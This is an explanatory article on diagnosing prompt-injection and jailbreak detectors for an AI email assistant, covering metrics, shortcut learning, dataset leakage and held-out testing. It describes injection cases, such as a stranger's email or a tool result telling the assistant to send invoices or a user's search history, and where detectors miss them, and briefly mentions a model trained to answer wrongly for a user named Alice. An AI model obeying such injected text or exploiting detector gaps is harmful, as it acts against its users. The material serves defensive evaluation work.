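# Using AI to find out what a classifier detects and what it misses

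## What a detector is and what it means to diagnose one

A detector is a trained classifier that gives each input a score for how likely it is to belong to a target class. Examples include spam filters and programs that screen chest X-rays for pneumonia. Training adjusts the detector's parameters until its scores fit the labels on a large collection of examples, without anyone writing down the rules it uses. The people who deploy it often know little beyond how well it did on a test set. Diagnosing a detector means finding out which properties of an input change its score and which members of the target class it misses. Language models can now do a good part of this work, because they can read thousands of examples, suggest what a detector might be responding to, and write inputs to test those suggestions.

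### An email assistant and its detector

Suppose a company's staff use an email assistant, a language model that can search a mailbox, summarise threads and send replies. Anyone who knows an address can put text into that mailbox. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (Hashmi, Patel and Yin, 2026) explains that the assistant retrieves a stranger's message into the same context as its user's request, and instructions in the message can lead it to send mail or leak information against the user's wishes. So the company places a detector between the mailbox and the assistant. The detector has an AUC of 0.99 on its own test set, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, and its owner wants to know what it catches.

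The detector should catch three kinds of attack. The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines a jailbreak as a prompt from the system's own user that aims to get around restrictions on the model's output. In a direct prompt injection, the user is also the attacker, and supplies instructions that compete with more trusted ones, such as the developer's description of the assistant's job. In an indirect prompt injection, a third party hides an instruction in a document, web page or email that the assistant reads while working for an innocent user.

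The borders between these attack types are not firm. NIST treats jailbreaks and direct injections as overlapping kinds of direct attack, while *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) calls a request a direct injection if it conflicts with constraints set by the particular system, and a jailbreak if it asks for something the agent may not do in any context. Datasets widen the class further. The benchmark Fomin assembled in *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) also counts undisguised requests for harmful material and attempts to extract hidden system information.

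Indirect attacks matter most for an email assistant, and wording alone does not define them. "Please send the March invoices to this address" is an ordinary instruction from the user but may be an attack if it comes from a stranger. A security newsletter can quote an attack word for word and do no harm. Hashmi and colleagues trained a text detector on two collections of attacks and ordinary text. It flagged 65.2% of the harmless examples in NotInject, a set of 339 texts that contain words typical of attacks.

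### From scores to decisions

A detector turns scores into decisions by flagging every input that scores above a threshold. Here is an invented test with 10,000 emails.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless emails | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |

Recall is the share of attacks that the detector flags, here 80%, and the miss rate is the remaining 20%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless emails that it flags, 99 out of 9,900, or 1%. Accuracy is useless for this task because a program that never flagged anything would be right on 99% of the emails, while the detector in the table is right on 98.8%.

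Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false-positive rate. AUC does not depend on the threshold. It is the share of all pairs of one attack and one harmless email (990,000 pairs in this test) in which the attack has the higher score. Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, distinguish this ranking view from the deployment view, in which the detector must allow or block each input, and note that harmless prompts often make up most of real traffic. If one email in 10,000 is an attack, the detector in the table raises about 125 false alarms for each attack it catches.

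AUC also averages over kinds of attack, and this matters more for a diagnosis. The AUC on a test set is the mean of the AUCs for each kind of attack against the same harmless inputs, weighted by the number of attacks of each kind. Suppose 98% of the attacks in a test set are jailbreaks and direct injections, which a detector always scores above the harmless inputs, and 2% are indirect injections, on which it does no better than chance. Its AUC is 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.99. The same detector would be nearly useless for protecting an email assistant, where nearly every attack is indirect. A detection gap is a describable kind of attack that a detector misses much more often than others, and a detector with an AUC of 0.99 can still have a large one.

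### Kinds of detector, and what one can examine

The most familiar design is the fine-tuned text classifier, a small pretrained language model (often DeBERTa) trained further on texts labeled "attack" or "harmless". You can't predict much about what a detector will catch from its design alone. Fomin ran two public detectors built on the same DeBERTa base, one from ProtectAI and one from deepset. ProtectAI's detector flagged 4.2% of harmless inputs but only 8% of indirect injections. Deepset's caught 99.8% of attacks but also flagged 82.4% of harmless inputs.

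A probe is a much smaller classifier, often a logistic regression, trained on activations, which are the numbers a language model computes as it processes an input. Fomin's main probe uses the activations from the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, at the final token of the user's message. A company that rents its assistant from a provider can't access the assistant's activations, but it can run a small open model alongside the assistant and use that model's activations instead.

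The remaining design needs no training, because a developer asks a general language model to judge whether a text is an attack. Hashmi and colleagues had OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini return a probability and a short reason. The prompt is part of this kind of detector, and its wording can change the results considerably. When Fomin tried four wordings on one model, the share of indirect injections it flagged ranged from 11%, with a false-positive rate of 1.4%, to 93%, with a false-positive rate of 18.9%. The reason a model gives is easy to read, but it is also generated text and may not describe what led to the verdict, so its accuracy needs to be tested.

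How deeply someone can diagnose a detector depends on their access to it. Security researchers classify an attacker's knowledge of a system as black-box, grey-box or white-box, and a defender's access varies in much the same way.

Anyone who can submit a text to a classifier and see its score can test what the classifier relies on by changing one thing in the text and submitting it again. In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) built an AI agent that studies image models using only the scores they return. It found, for example, that the image model CLIP recognises teachers by the classroom behind them. Scores can't show where such a dependence came from, and these experiments may miss other dependences because they test only the changes someone thought to make.

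With the training data, the owner can see what the detector could have learned, such as which phrases and formats occur with the attack label, and which kinds of attack are absent. The owner can also retrain the detector without part of the data. The weights show the detector's internals, and for a simple detector they almost fully explain what it detects. For example, the main text classifier of Hashmi and colleagues is a linear model with one weight for each of at most 30,000 words and word pairs, and anyone can sort that list. A neural network has no such list, so reading its internals requires other methods.

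### Shortcuts

A detector can do well on its test set and still respond to the wrong things. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to harder conditions. In the paper's toy example, a network learns to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left and the moons are in the other two corners, and the network learns the location. It scores well on new pictures with the same layout but does no better than guessing once the shapes move. Rules based on shape, the number of white pixels or location all give the right answers for that layout, so no test set that shares it can show which rule the network learned.

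A medical case shows how much a shortcut can raise a classifier's score. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a neural network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2% of the images had a pneumonia label, and from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% did. The network had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two places, but only 0.815 on images from a third hospital system, in Indiana. A model that ignored the images and ranked patients by their hospital's pneumonia rate reached 0.861 on the first test. The hospital is easy to identify from an X-ray because technicians put a metal token in the corner of the frame to mark left and right, and the tokens often differ from site to site.

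Zech and colleagues then built training sets that differed only in the pneumonia rate at each hospital. When the rate was 5% at both Mount Sinai and the NIH, the network scored 0.739 on those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it scored 0.899 on those hospitals and 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana scores are rough because that set had only 39 cases of pneumonia, but the direction is clear enough. When the hospital was a stronger predictor of pneumonia in the training data, the network scored higher on the hospitals it was trained on and lower in Indiana.

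Attack detectors face the same temptation in a stronger form. In the benchmark that Fomin used, six datasets contain only attacks and five contain only harmless text, among them a well-known archive of emails from the company Enron, so any trace of where a text came from gives away its label. (The probe's AUC fell from 0.996 to 0.912 on datasets that training had left out.)

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

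In the X-ray case, Zech and colleagues trained a second network, separate from the pneumonia classifier, to identify which hospital an image came from. It was correct for over 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. Geirhos and colleagues' retelling is not quite accurate, because it says the pneumonia classifier had learned to identify hospitals with near-perfect accuracy. The second network's result shows that the images contain enough information to identify the hospital, but not that the pneumonia classifier used it. The evidence that it did comes from the experiment with uneven rates.

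If somebody reports that the email detector "goes by the word *ignore*", they could mean any of three things. The word may predict the label in the training data. The detector may rely on the word, so that its score changes when someone adds or removes the word and keeps the rest of the email as similar as possible. Or the word may be relevant to the task itself, so that an email really is more suspect for containing it. These claims are easy to confuse, but each can be true when the other two are false, so a diagnosis has to keep them separate.

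*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) measured separately whether a pattern predicts a label and whether a classifier relies on that pattern. The main test case was deciding whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In the training data, the odds of a contradiction are 2.86 times as high when the word *never* appears, but this does not show that any classifier uses the word. To find out what the classifiers used, Ravuru and Srivastava took ten patterns that predicted a label and had a language model edit examples to remove each pattern without changing the relation between the sentences. They then recorded how far the classifier's prediction moved. BERT, an older language model, relied on nine of the patterns. RoBERTa, a relative of BERT with stronger pretraining, relied on six, although both had trained on the same data. Neither model relied on the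 pattern of *always* or *every* in the first sentence and *never* or *no* in the second, even though its odds ratio was 10.01.

Reliance is a property of a particular detector, so it cannot be determined from the dataset alone. What the task requires is a separate question. In two collections of film reviews, Ravuru and Srivastava found words that predicted a favourable or unfavourable label with average odds ratios of about 5. None of the 13 patterns they could test changed the classifier's score when it was edited out. They had expected this, since words of praise predict the label because praise is what the task measures. The design of the edits probably matters too. A review that is still favourable after the edit must contain praise in some other form, and a classifier that responds to praise in general will keep its score. If a property cannot be removed without changing the true label,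 the task requires it and it is not a shortcut. Applying this test requires knowing the true label, and therefore knowing what the task is.

For the email detector, the required property is roughly that an outsider's text tries to make the assistant do something its user did not ask for. A single word is far from enough to establish that. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that inserting one word common in attack data into harmless prompts raised false refusals by the defended systems by up to 50%, while control words of similar length had no such effect. The defences relied on the word because it predicts the label, although the task does not require it.

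The opposite mismatch, where a detector lacks information that the definition depends on, is harder to notice. A detector that receives only the text of an email cannot compare it with the user's request, although the definition of the attack refers to that request. When Hashmi and colleagues added signals based on this comparison and on checks for risky actions, the mean F1 score over five benchmarks (F1 combines recall with the share of flags that are correct) rose modestly, from 0.348 to 0.406. Listing the signals that a text-only detector relies on would not have revealed that this comparison was missing.

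### What an AI investigator contributes, and in what order

An investigator here is a language model, or an agent built on one, used to diagnose the detector. It is most useful as a source of ideas about the data. Ravuru and Srivastava have a language model read batches of training examples without their labels, propose patterns, and write each one as a line of code that returns true or false. To test the patterns, a program runs each line on 5,000 examples, counts the results, and rechecks every apparent association on a held-out portion.

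To find out which patterns a detector relies on, the investigator writes test inputs. Ravuru and Srivastava had one model edit inputs to remove a pattern and a model from another developer judge whether the edits preserved the meaning. A program then confirmed that the pattern was gone. In an audit of 100 edits that passed, 94 had kept their true label. That is accurate enough to measure an average shift in scores, but less reliable for drawing a conclusion from a single example. An agent can go further by choosing each experiment based on the results of the last one.

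An investigator can draft a definition and pick out training examples that look nothing like the company's mail, but it cannot settle what the task requires. Geirhos and colleagues write that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". For the email detector, the beholder is the owner, who has to decide whether, say, a pushy sales email that addresses the assistant by name counts as an attack.

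The owner starts by writing down what the detector should flag and comparing that with the training data. The next step is to test the detector on datasets and attack types left out of training, and to count its misses and false alarms at the threshold in use. These tests show which failures need explaining. The investigator then reads the misses and false alarms, proposes signals that might explain them, and tests each proposal with controlled edits. If the owner has the weights, examining the detector's internals can reveal signals that nobody thought to edit. An agent may run much of this loop alone, but then someone has to check the agent too, for example by testing it on classifiers deliberately built to rely on a known signal. Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues built 130 image models for this purpose. The last step is to repair the detector and repeat the tests, because retraining can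 remove one shortcut and leave the detector with another.

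## Comparing the deployed task with the training data

The owner of a detector can learn a lot about it before running any experiments by comparing the task it has to do with the examples it was trained on. Where the two differ, the detector may have learned the wrong thing, and many of the differences are easy to see when someone reads the data with the task in mind.

### Why training does not single out the intended signal

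Training reduces a loss, a number that grows as the detector's scores move away from the labels. Two rules that give the same scores on the training examples have the same loss, even if they respond to different things. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, by Li and colleagues, expresses this in terms of mutual information. For a training text x with label z and a surface property φ(x), such as the presence of a certain word, the mutual information I(φ(x); z) is the number of bits by which knowing the property reduces uncertainty about the label. If I(φ(x); z) is much larger than I(intent; z), the same measure for the text's intent, training can minimise the loss through the surface property alone, and the model may end up rejecting any text that has that property.

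The condition is stronger than the argument requires. If every label correctly records intent, no surface property can carry more information about the label than intent does, but a surface property that carries as much is enough. Suppose half the training texts are attacks, and the word *override* appears in every attack and in no harmless text. The word and the intent each carry one full bit of information about the label, and a detector that only looks for the word makes no errors for training to correct.

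The argument shows that a detector can reach a low training loss by relying on a shortcut. A detector that learned intent would have an equally low loss, so the argument doesn't show that any particular detector took the shortcut. Li and colleagues therefore treat reliance on the shortcut as a hypothesis and test it separately, with harmless prompts that vary in position, wording or topic. Their premise that attacks in many defence datasets "follow narrow structural patterns" is about the data, so an owner can check it without using the detector.

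### Writing down the task

The check needs something to compare the data with, so the owner first writes down what counts as a positive, what one input is, where inputs come from and what they look like in use. For the email assistant, a first draft might read:

Each input is everything that a single tool call (a search, an opened thread, a calendar lookup) returns to the assistant. Strangers may have written any part of it. It is a structured record with headers, signatures and quoted replies, and it may be long. An input is positive if it contains text from anyone but the user that is meant to make the assistant do something the user did not ask for.

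In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) asked two language model judges almost the same question as the one in that last sentence. Each sentence of the draft already rules out some training data. For example, *PromptShield* (2025) separates conversational data, where a person talks to a chatbot, from application-structured data, where a program combines its own instruction with outside text. By its definition, only application-structured data is open to prompt injection, so chat messages can give a detector examples of harmless text but not of injections.

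Writing the draft also requires decisions about awkward cases, such as whether the detector must flag an email that makes the assistant answer in Base64, a way of encoding text. Liu classes this as an attack that changes how the assistant does the user's own task, separate from attacks that start an unrelated task or cause a consequential action such as a payment. Another decision is whether the detector must flag an attempt that would never work. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) requires its detector to block successful jailbreaks but lets it classify failed ones either way.

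Sometimes a label depends on something the text does not contain. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) discuss this problem in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, which concerns detectors meant to notice when an AI system deliberately misleads people. For example, researchers have trained a model to give wrong answers whenever the user is named Alice, but the model may be carrying out a trained response without trying to make Alice believe anything. It is similarly unclear whether a model playing a dishonest character is trying to mislead anyone. Smith and colleagues argue that one has to vary the situation and see how the behaviour changes to settle such a label, and they conclude that the field currently lacks the examples it needs.

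Email is easier because much of the missing information exists somewhere. Annotators can usually tell whether the message about the March invoices is an attack if they can see the sender and the user's request. If they see only the message's text, they have to judge by its wording, and a detector trained on their labels will learn to do the same.

### Several tasks under one label

Public training data rarely follow a definition this narrow. Fomin's benchmark labels all its kinds of attack "malicious". One example with this label asks how to obtain and use firearms illegally, which is a harmful topic but doesn't hijack the assistant. Another hijacks the assistant through a request hidden in the data a shopping tool returns. The request is to email the user's search history to a stranger, and its topic looks ordinary.

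Pooling datasets can make a text's source dataset more informative about its label than whether the text contains an injected instruction. For example, an invented pool might contain 500 harmless texts, 250 injected instructions and 250 undisguised harmful requests, with the last two groups labelled "attack". Knowing whether a text contains an injected instruction gives only 0.31 bits about the label, because the harmful requests are also labelled "attack". If each group comes from its own dataset, knowing the dataset gives the full bit. A detector trained on this pool does better by recognising datasets than by recognising injections. It may also learn to detect harmful subject matter, which doesn't help it find injections in a mailbox.

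Results from existing detectors show that the pooled tasks are very different. In Fomin's tests, ProtectAI's prompt-injection detector flagged none of the harmful requests. LlamaGuard, Meta's classifier for unsafe conversations, flagged 97.4% of them but only 27.4% of the indirect injections. A single recall figure for the whole pool would not show how either detector performs on each task.

The word "adversarial" has the same problem. In the forum thread *I trained a Prompt Injection Classifier Using a 14M Parameter Discriminator*, by DeshwalX, a commenter listed six things it might mean, including an intent to override earlier instructions, an instruction inside untrusted data, attack-like wording, and security documentation that only describes an attack. The commenter also noted that the classifier's training data label "adversarial" and "harmful" separately, which gives four combinations.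 The email detector mostly needs adversarial texts on harmless topics, and an owner can count how many of these the training data contain.

Narrower labels also need checking. Piet and colleagues found the labels in JailbreakHub, a collection of jailbreaks gathered online, inaccurate enough to need considerable relabelling by hand. They treat each jailbreak as an exploit, the wording meant to get past the model's safeguards, followed by a payload, the harmful request itself. A classifier's owner can use this split to check whether both parts vary in a dataset. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) examines one released attack set in which the prompts share the same request and differ mainly in the string of characters appended to it. A detector could catch the whole set by recognising that one request. To test whether detection extends beyond it, the study builds 850 prompts, each with a different request,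 and also runs the requests without the appended strings.

### When the source gives away the label

Fomin's benchmark combines 18 datasets, or 17 if the two that share a system prompt are counted as one. Of its 105,034 texts, 47% are attacks. Six of the 17 datasets are mixed, although one of them, BIPIA, a set of injections in emails, tables and code, is 95.3% attacks. The other eleven each have a single label, so a classifier can infer the label from any trace of the source. Some of these traces are obvious. For example, all 10,114 attempts at password extraction come with the same system prompt, which tells the model to guard a secret password, so a classifier can label about a tenth of the benchmark just by recognising that prompt.

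Based on the counts for each dataset, a program that ranked texts only by the share of attacks in their source dataset would have an AUC of about 0.97 on this benchmark. The X-ray study ranked patients by hospital in the same way. Most of the probe's apparent skill can therefore be matched without reading the texts. The probe's AUC in ordinary cross-validation is higher, at 0.996, so it must also separate attacks from harmless texts within the mixed datasets.

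A real detector has to infer the source from the text. To test how easy that is, Fomin trained a logistic regression to name the dataset from Llama-3.1-8B's activations. It was right for 89.1% of texts using the last layer's raw activations and 96.6% using sparse-autoencoder features from an earlier layer, compared with 14% for always guessing the largest dataset. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that splits activations into many mostly inactive components, called features, which are often easier to interpret than single neurons. As with the network that recognised hospitals, this result shows that the information is present, but not that the attack probe uses it. Fomin finds some overlap between the directions that encode the dataset and those the probe relies on, but does not claim that shortcuts cause the probe's losses on unseen datasets.

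Owners can make the same comparison for any text classifier, and it is also useful for new benchmarks. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) takes most of its injections from three public datasets and its harmless texts from four others. A language model paraphrased every harmless text one to three times. Unless the injections were paraphrased the same way, a classifier could use the model's style to recognize harmless texts.

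Dataset builders can also remove a clue by design. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) places both attacks and harmless instructions inside a quoted block and after it, so that position does not determine the label. It checks this with a baseline rule that labels everything inside the block malicious and everything after it harmless. If this rule did well, position would still predict the label. The dataset also includes harmless questions about ignoring whitespace in a programming language, because attack vocabulary is a clue too.

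### How deployed inputs tend to differ

Even a dataset with accurate labels and well-mixed sources may differ greatly from the deployed inputs. Length is the best-measured difference. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers trained most of the probes on short prompts and tested them on attacks placed among very long stretches of code. A linear probe that averages over the prompt missed 13.69% of attacks in short prompts and 99.13% of those in long ones. For a probe that learns how much weight to give each token, the miss rates were 9.98% and 87.88%.

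The averaging probe can miss an attack in a long prompt because it averages over every token. Its score is (1/n) Σ w·xⱼ, where xⱼ is the activation at token j, w is the probe's list of weights and n is the number of tokens. A 50-token attack makes up half of a 100-token prompt but only one part in 2,000 of a 100,000-token prompt, where it barely changes the score. Training on long prompts cut a weighted probe's miss rate to 1.34%, at 22 times the training cost. These probes look for harmful requests rather than injections, and few email threads reach 100,000 tokens, but an instruction buried in a thread is diluted in the same way.

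The form of the input also matters. An agent's detector usually receives tool outputs, which are records with field names and brackets rather than prose. Liu ran fifteen detectors on such records. The second version of ProtectAI's detector flagged 1.2% of ordinary business emails but 30.1% of harmless tool outputs from AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks such as handling email and calendars. PIGuard, another public detector, gave a score of 1.00 to a record whose whole message was "Password updated."

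Liu then searched PIGuard's training data and found 1,116 complete inputs from BIPIA. At a 1% false-positive rate, PIGuard detected 95.1% of injections on BIPIA and 2.1% on AgentDojo. The training data also contained 53 of the 62 attack instructions from another benchmark, InjecAgent, but only as short prompts. When Liu inserted all 62 into tool outputs, PIGuard detected 52.1% of the instances whose instructions were in the training data and 55.8% of the rest. Training on the instructions as short prompts apparently didn't help PIGuard detect them in tool outputs.

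The form of the training inputs looks like one strong influence among several on where a detector works. Liu goes a little too far in concluding that form is decisive, because only nine of the attacks were unfamiliar and the fifteen detectors' results don't consistently match the form of their training inputs. Sheltron, whose documentation reports training on agent inputs, caught 20.1% of the AgentDojo injections, while the larger version of Meta's Prompt Guard 2, whose documentation reports none, caught 69.4%. Most developers publish too little about their training data to separate the effect of form from the other influences.

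Deployed inputs also change over time. When Piet and colleagues trained a detector on one month of jailbreaks, its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the following nine months. A comparison with deployed inputs therefore needs a date.

### Having a language model describe the differences

An owner can easily measure length and layout, but can only measure differences that somebody has thought of. In *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022) used a language model to suggest differences. They showed GPT-3 five texts from each of two groups and had it complete a sentence about how the groups differ, repeating this with other samples until they had 60 candidate statements. A second model then took 400 random pairs, one text from each group, and judged which text each statement fitted better. They ranked the statements by how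 reliably these judgments separated the two groups. On 54 classification tasks, the best version of the method produced a description close to a human one 76% of the time.

The system of Zhong and colleagues found differences between classes in two datasets that a classifier's owner would want to know about. Researchers had been using the first dataset, SUBJ, to test whether models can tell subjective from objective sentences. The system described its two classes as quotes from film reviews and plot summaries of films, which is how they were collected, according to the paper that introduced the dataset. The second dataset was a collection of spam text messages, and the system reported that spam had more hyperlinks. Zhong and colleagues then wrote ten harmless messages with links and gave them to a classifier that was 99% accurate on that collection. The classifier labelled all ten as spam,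 but none of them after the links were removed.

A follow-up, *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), adds two things that a comparison of training data with email needs. One is a stated goal. Chat prompts and business mail differ in countless ways, and a model without guidance will report the most obvious. In tests where the groups differed both in a relevant way and in a more conspicuous irrelevant one, the version with a goal was right 12% more often. The other addition is a set of held-out texts. The system sees half of each group, and evaluators check its statements on the other half. Let T(h, x) be a judge's certainty, from 0 to 1, that statement h is true of text x. The validity of h is then

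V(h) = (average T(h, x) over group A) − (average T(h, x) over group B),

with a significance test for whether V is above zero. Zhong and colleagues warn that such a system discovers correlation rather than causation.

*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) applies the same division to the outputs of two models. A language model proposes a difference after reading about 20 pairs of responses, and a statistical test then checks it on responses to other prompts. Attack data need a stricter split that keeps all texts built from the same template on the same side. Otherwise, a statement about the template will pass the check.

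*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses sparse-autoencoder features in place of the language model that proposes hypotheses. The method runs all the texts through one language model, records which of about 61,000 labelled features appear in each text, and subtracts each feature's frequency in one group from its frequency in the other. A language model then rewrites the labels of the top features and checks the resulting statements. This cost between a half and an eighth as much as using language models alone, and it was better at finding rare patterns. When the researchers hid ten texts with odd combinations, such as Croatian full of emojis, among 990 others, the features revealed the combinations, while a language model reading the whole set found them only in some orderings of the texts. The method has drawbacks for attack data, because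 the company that supplied the features had removed many that concern harmful content, and its service accepted at most 2,048 tokens per text.

### Training prompts beside the company's mail

Nearly all the email in Fomin's pool comes from three sources. LLMail, a collection of entries to an attack contest, supplies 9,998 attacks, each with a "Subject:" followed by a "Body:". The Enron archive supplies 10,000 harmless messages. BIPIA adds many more attacks, but only about 700 harmless texts, spread over emails, code and tables. If the email detector was trained on a similar pool, it had many chances to learn how contest entries differ from an American energy company's email from around 2000.

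The owner draws 600 training attacks, 600 harmless training texts and 600 recent tool outputs from the company's own mailbox that someone has checked for attacks. An investigator reads half of each group, looking for properties that could mislead an attack detector in a mailbox, and proposes 60 statements. A program or a language model then checks every statement on the other half. Code is better wherever a rule can decide, and Zhong and colleagues found their model less reliable than a rule even at spotting hyperlinks. With 60 statements, a significance level of 0.05 would let through about three by chance, so the owner adopts the stricter 0.001 that Zhong and colleagues used in their follow-up. Here are four statements that might pass, with invented figures.

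| Statement | Training attacks | Harmless training texts | Company mail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a subject field followed by a body field | 20% | 1% | 100% |
| Quotes earlier messages in a thread | 1% | 9% | 58% |
| Consists mainly of a request to an AI system | 85% | 70% | 2% |
| Mentions a password or hidden instructions | 30% | 1% | 4% |

The first two columns show what the detector could have learned, and the third shows how that would affect its results in use. The subject-and-body layout is associated with attacks in training but appears in all of the company's mail, so a detector that relies on it will raise false alarms throughout the mailbox. Quoted replies are associated with harmless text, so an attacker's message inside a long thread might get too low a score. Requests to an AI system are a weak clue because they are common under both labels. They are almost absent from the mailbox,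 however, so the detector has seen very little text like the mail it now has to judge, and its scores on that mail can't be predicted. The owner has to decide whether a mention of a password should count as suspicious, because it may be a fair reason for suspicion in a stranger's email but is routine in a notice from the IT department.

The owner would most like a column for attacks on the company's own mailbox, but the table doesn't have one because the company has hardly any such attacks. For other agents, Liu built a substitute by inserting published attacks into the data that harmless tool calls read, running the calls again, and labelling an output as injected if it differed from the clean one.

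## Testing on datasets and attack types the detector has not seen

Comparing the training data with the company's mail gives the owner a list of ways the detector might fail. The owner can then measure how much worse it performs on unfamiliar inputs by retraining it without part of the data and testing it on that part. The result depends heavily on which part is left out.

### Why a random split flatters a detector

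The usual way to test a detector is to shuffle all the examples, train it on most of them and test it on the rest. Cross-validation repeats this with different splits so that every example is used for testing. Both are fair tests if the examples are independent samples of the inputs the detector will meet in use. Attack data are not, because people pass around a jailbreak that works and change a few words, and researchers generate thousands of prompts from a few dozen templates.

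When a dataset contains several prompts from each template, a detector tested on a random sample of it has usually trained on prompts from the same templates. For example, if a template produced five prompts and a random tenth of the data becomes the test set, the chance that a test prompt's other four versions are all in the test set too is about 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000. Most of the synthetic prompts in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* combine one of 12 task templates with one of 48 short documents. The fine-tuned classifier scored 100% on a random tenth of the training pool held out as a test set, but 70.1% of those test prompts had the same first 50 characters as a training prompt.

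Many collections also contain duplicate records. In *SoK*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) merged twenty public prompt-injection datasets and found that 48.8% of the 868,374 records were exact duplicates. Randomly splitting such a pool without first removing the duplicates will put many of the same texts in both the training and test sets.

*Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (2026) measured how much near-duplicates can raise the accuracy of malware classifiers that take programs rendered as images. Removing near-duplicates lowered accuracy by 5.3 to 10.5 points on the four datasets with substantial overlap between training and test images, and had no measurable effect on the two with little or none. The study also compared a classifier's accuracy on test items that have a near-duplicate in training with its accuracy on the rest, which requires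 no retraining. On the published split of one dataset, MalNet-Tiny, the difference was 22 points.

Even if no text appears in both the training and test sets, a random split puts examples from every source dataset in both, so clues about which dataset a text came from are as useful in testing as in training.

### Removing copies before splitting

The first fix is to remove duplicates from the whole pool at once, because checking each dataset separately misses copies that two datasets share. *CuratorKIT* (2026), a toolkit for preparing training data, looks for three kinds of duplicates. It finds identical texts by comparing hashes, which are short fingerprints of each text. It finds near-duplicates with MinHash, which quickly estimates what share of their three-character sequences two texts have in common. It finds paraphrases by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent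 a text's meaning.

Two attacks built from one template can still look like different texts if the rest of each prompt is long enough, so it is safer to keep or drop whole families of related prompts. *PIDS-Bench* puts every paraphrase and every disguised version of a source example on the same side of its split. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) applies a stricter rule, dropping a test prompt if more than half of its tokens lie in eight-token sequences that also occur in a single training message. If any prompt built from a jailbreak template fails this check, the rule drops the whole template, which removed 18 of 114. The rule wrongly flags some short prompts, matching harmful ones to harmless ones, but the researchers had settled on it before seeing the data and kept it.

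Filters like these can miss overlap between training and test data. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) compared candidate training texts with several test sets while building its corpus, but a scan of the finished corpus still showed overlap with 21.3% of the test prompts in one of those sets, Aegis-2.0.

Even with a perfect filter, a model can succeed by recognising a familiar pattern. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) describes cases where "the item is new, but the template is not", so this can happen when no test text has leaked. The owner can rule it out only by withholding whole groups of texts rather than individual ones.

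### Leaving out one dataset at a time

In a leave-one-dataset-out test, the owner of K datasets D₁, …, D_K trains K detectors. Each one trains on all the datasets except Dᵢ and is then ready for a test on Dᵢ:

LODOᵢ = M(f₋ᵢ, Dᵢ),

where f₋ᵢ is the detector trained without Dᵢ and M is the measure of performance. If Dᵢ contains only attacks, M has to be recall, and if it contains only harmless texts, M has to be the share that the detector leaves alone. AUC needs both classes, so Fomin pools the scores from all the runs and computes one AUC from them. Each run takes minutes for a logistic-regression probe, but the total cost could be prohibitive for a large fine-tuned model.

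On Fomin's benchmark of about 105,000 texts, the AUC of the Llama-3.1-8B probe fell from 0.996 to 0.912 when the probe was tested on datasets it had not seen. This means the share of pairs in which the probe scores a harmless text higher than an attack rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. The AUC also fell for probes on three other open-weight models.

| Base model | Cross-validation AUC | AUC with datasets left out | Gap in points |
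|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

These four probes have nearly the same cross-validation scores. The Llama probe scores lowest, although it is second best on unfamiliar datasets. For the other three models, Fomin chose the layer by its held-out accuracy, so the gaps between their cross-validation and held-out results are probably a little too small.

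The pooled figure is based on a single ranking of scores from 17 separately trained probes, which score on slightly different scales. The best threshold ranged from 0.01 on some datasets to 0.73 on another. Part of the loss may therefore come from shifts in the whole scale rather than from confusing attacks with harmless texts in the same dataset. Such shifts are still a problem for an owner who has to set one threshold in advance.

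Fomin also found that accuracy fell by an average of 12.5 points on five datasets that contain both attacks and harmless texts, so the many datasets with a single label do not fully explain the gap.

Duplicates don't explain the gap either. Fomin found that 10.5% of the texts had an exact copy in another dataset, all of them harmless prompts. Leaving out a dataset doesn't eliminate this kind of leakage, contrary to what Fomin writes, because the second copy stays in training. But Fomin is right that removing the duplicates would, if anything, widen the gap.

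### What the average hides

Six of the datasets have official test sets, which allow a direct comparison for the Llama probe. The two columns use different samples from each dataset, so small differences between them mean little.

| Dataset | Accuracy, same dataset in training | Accuracy, dataset left out | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav (jailbreaks and hijacked instructions) | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
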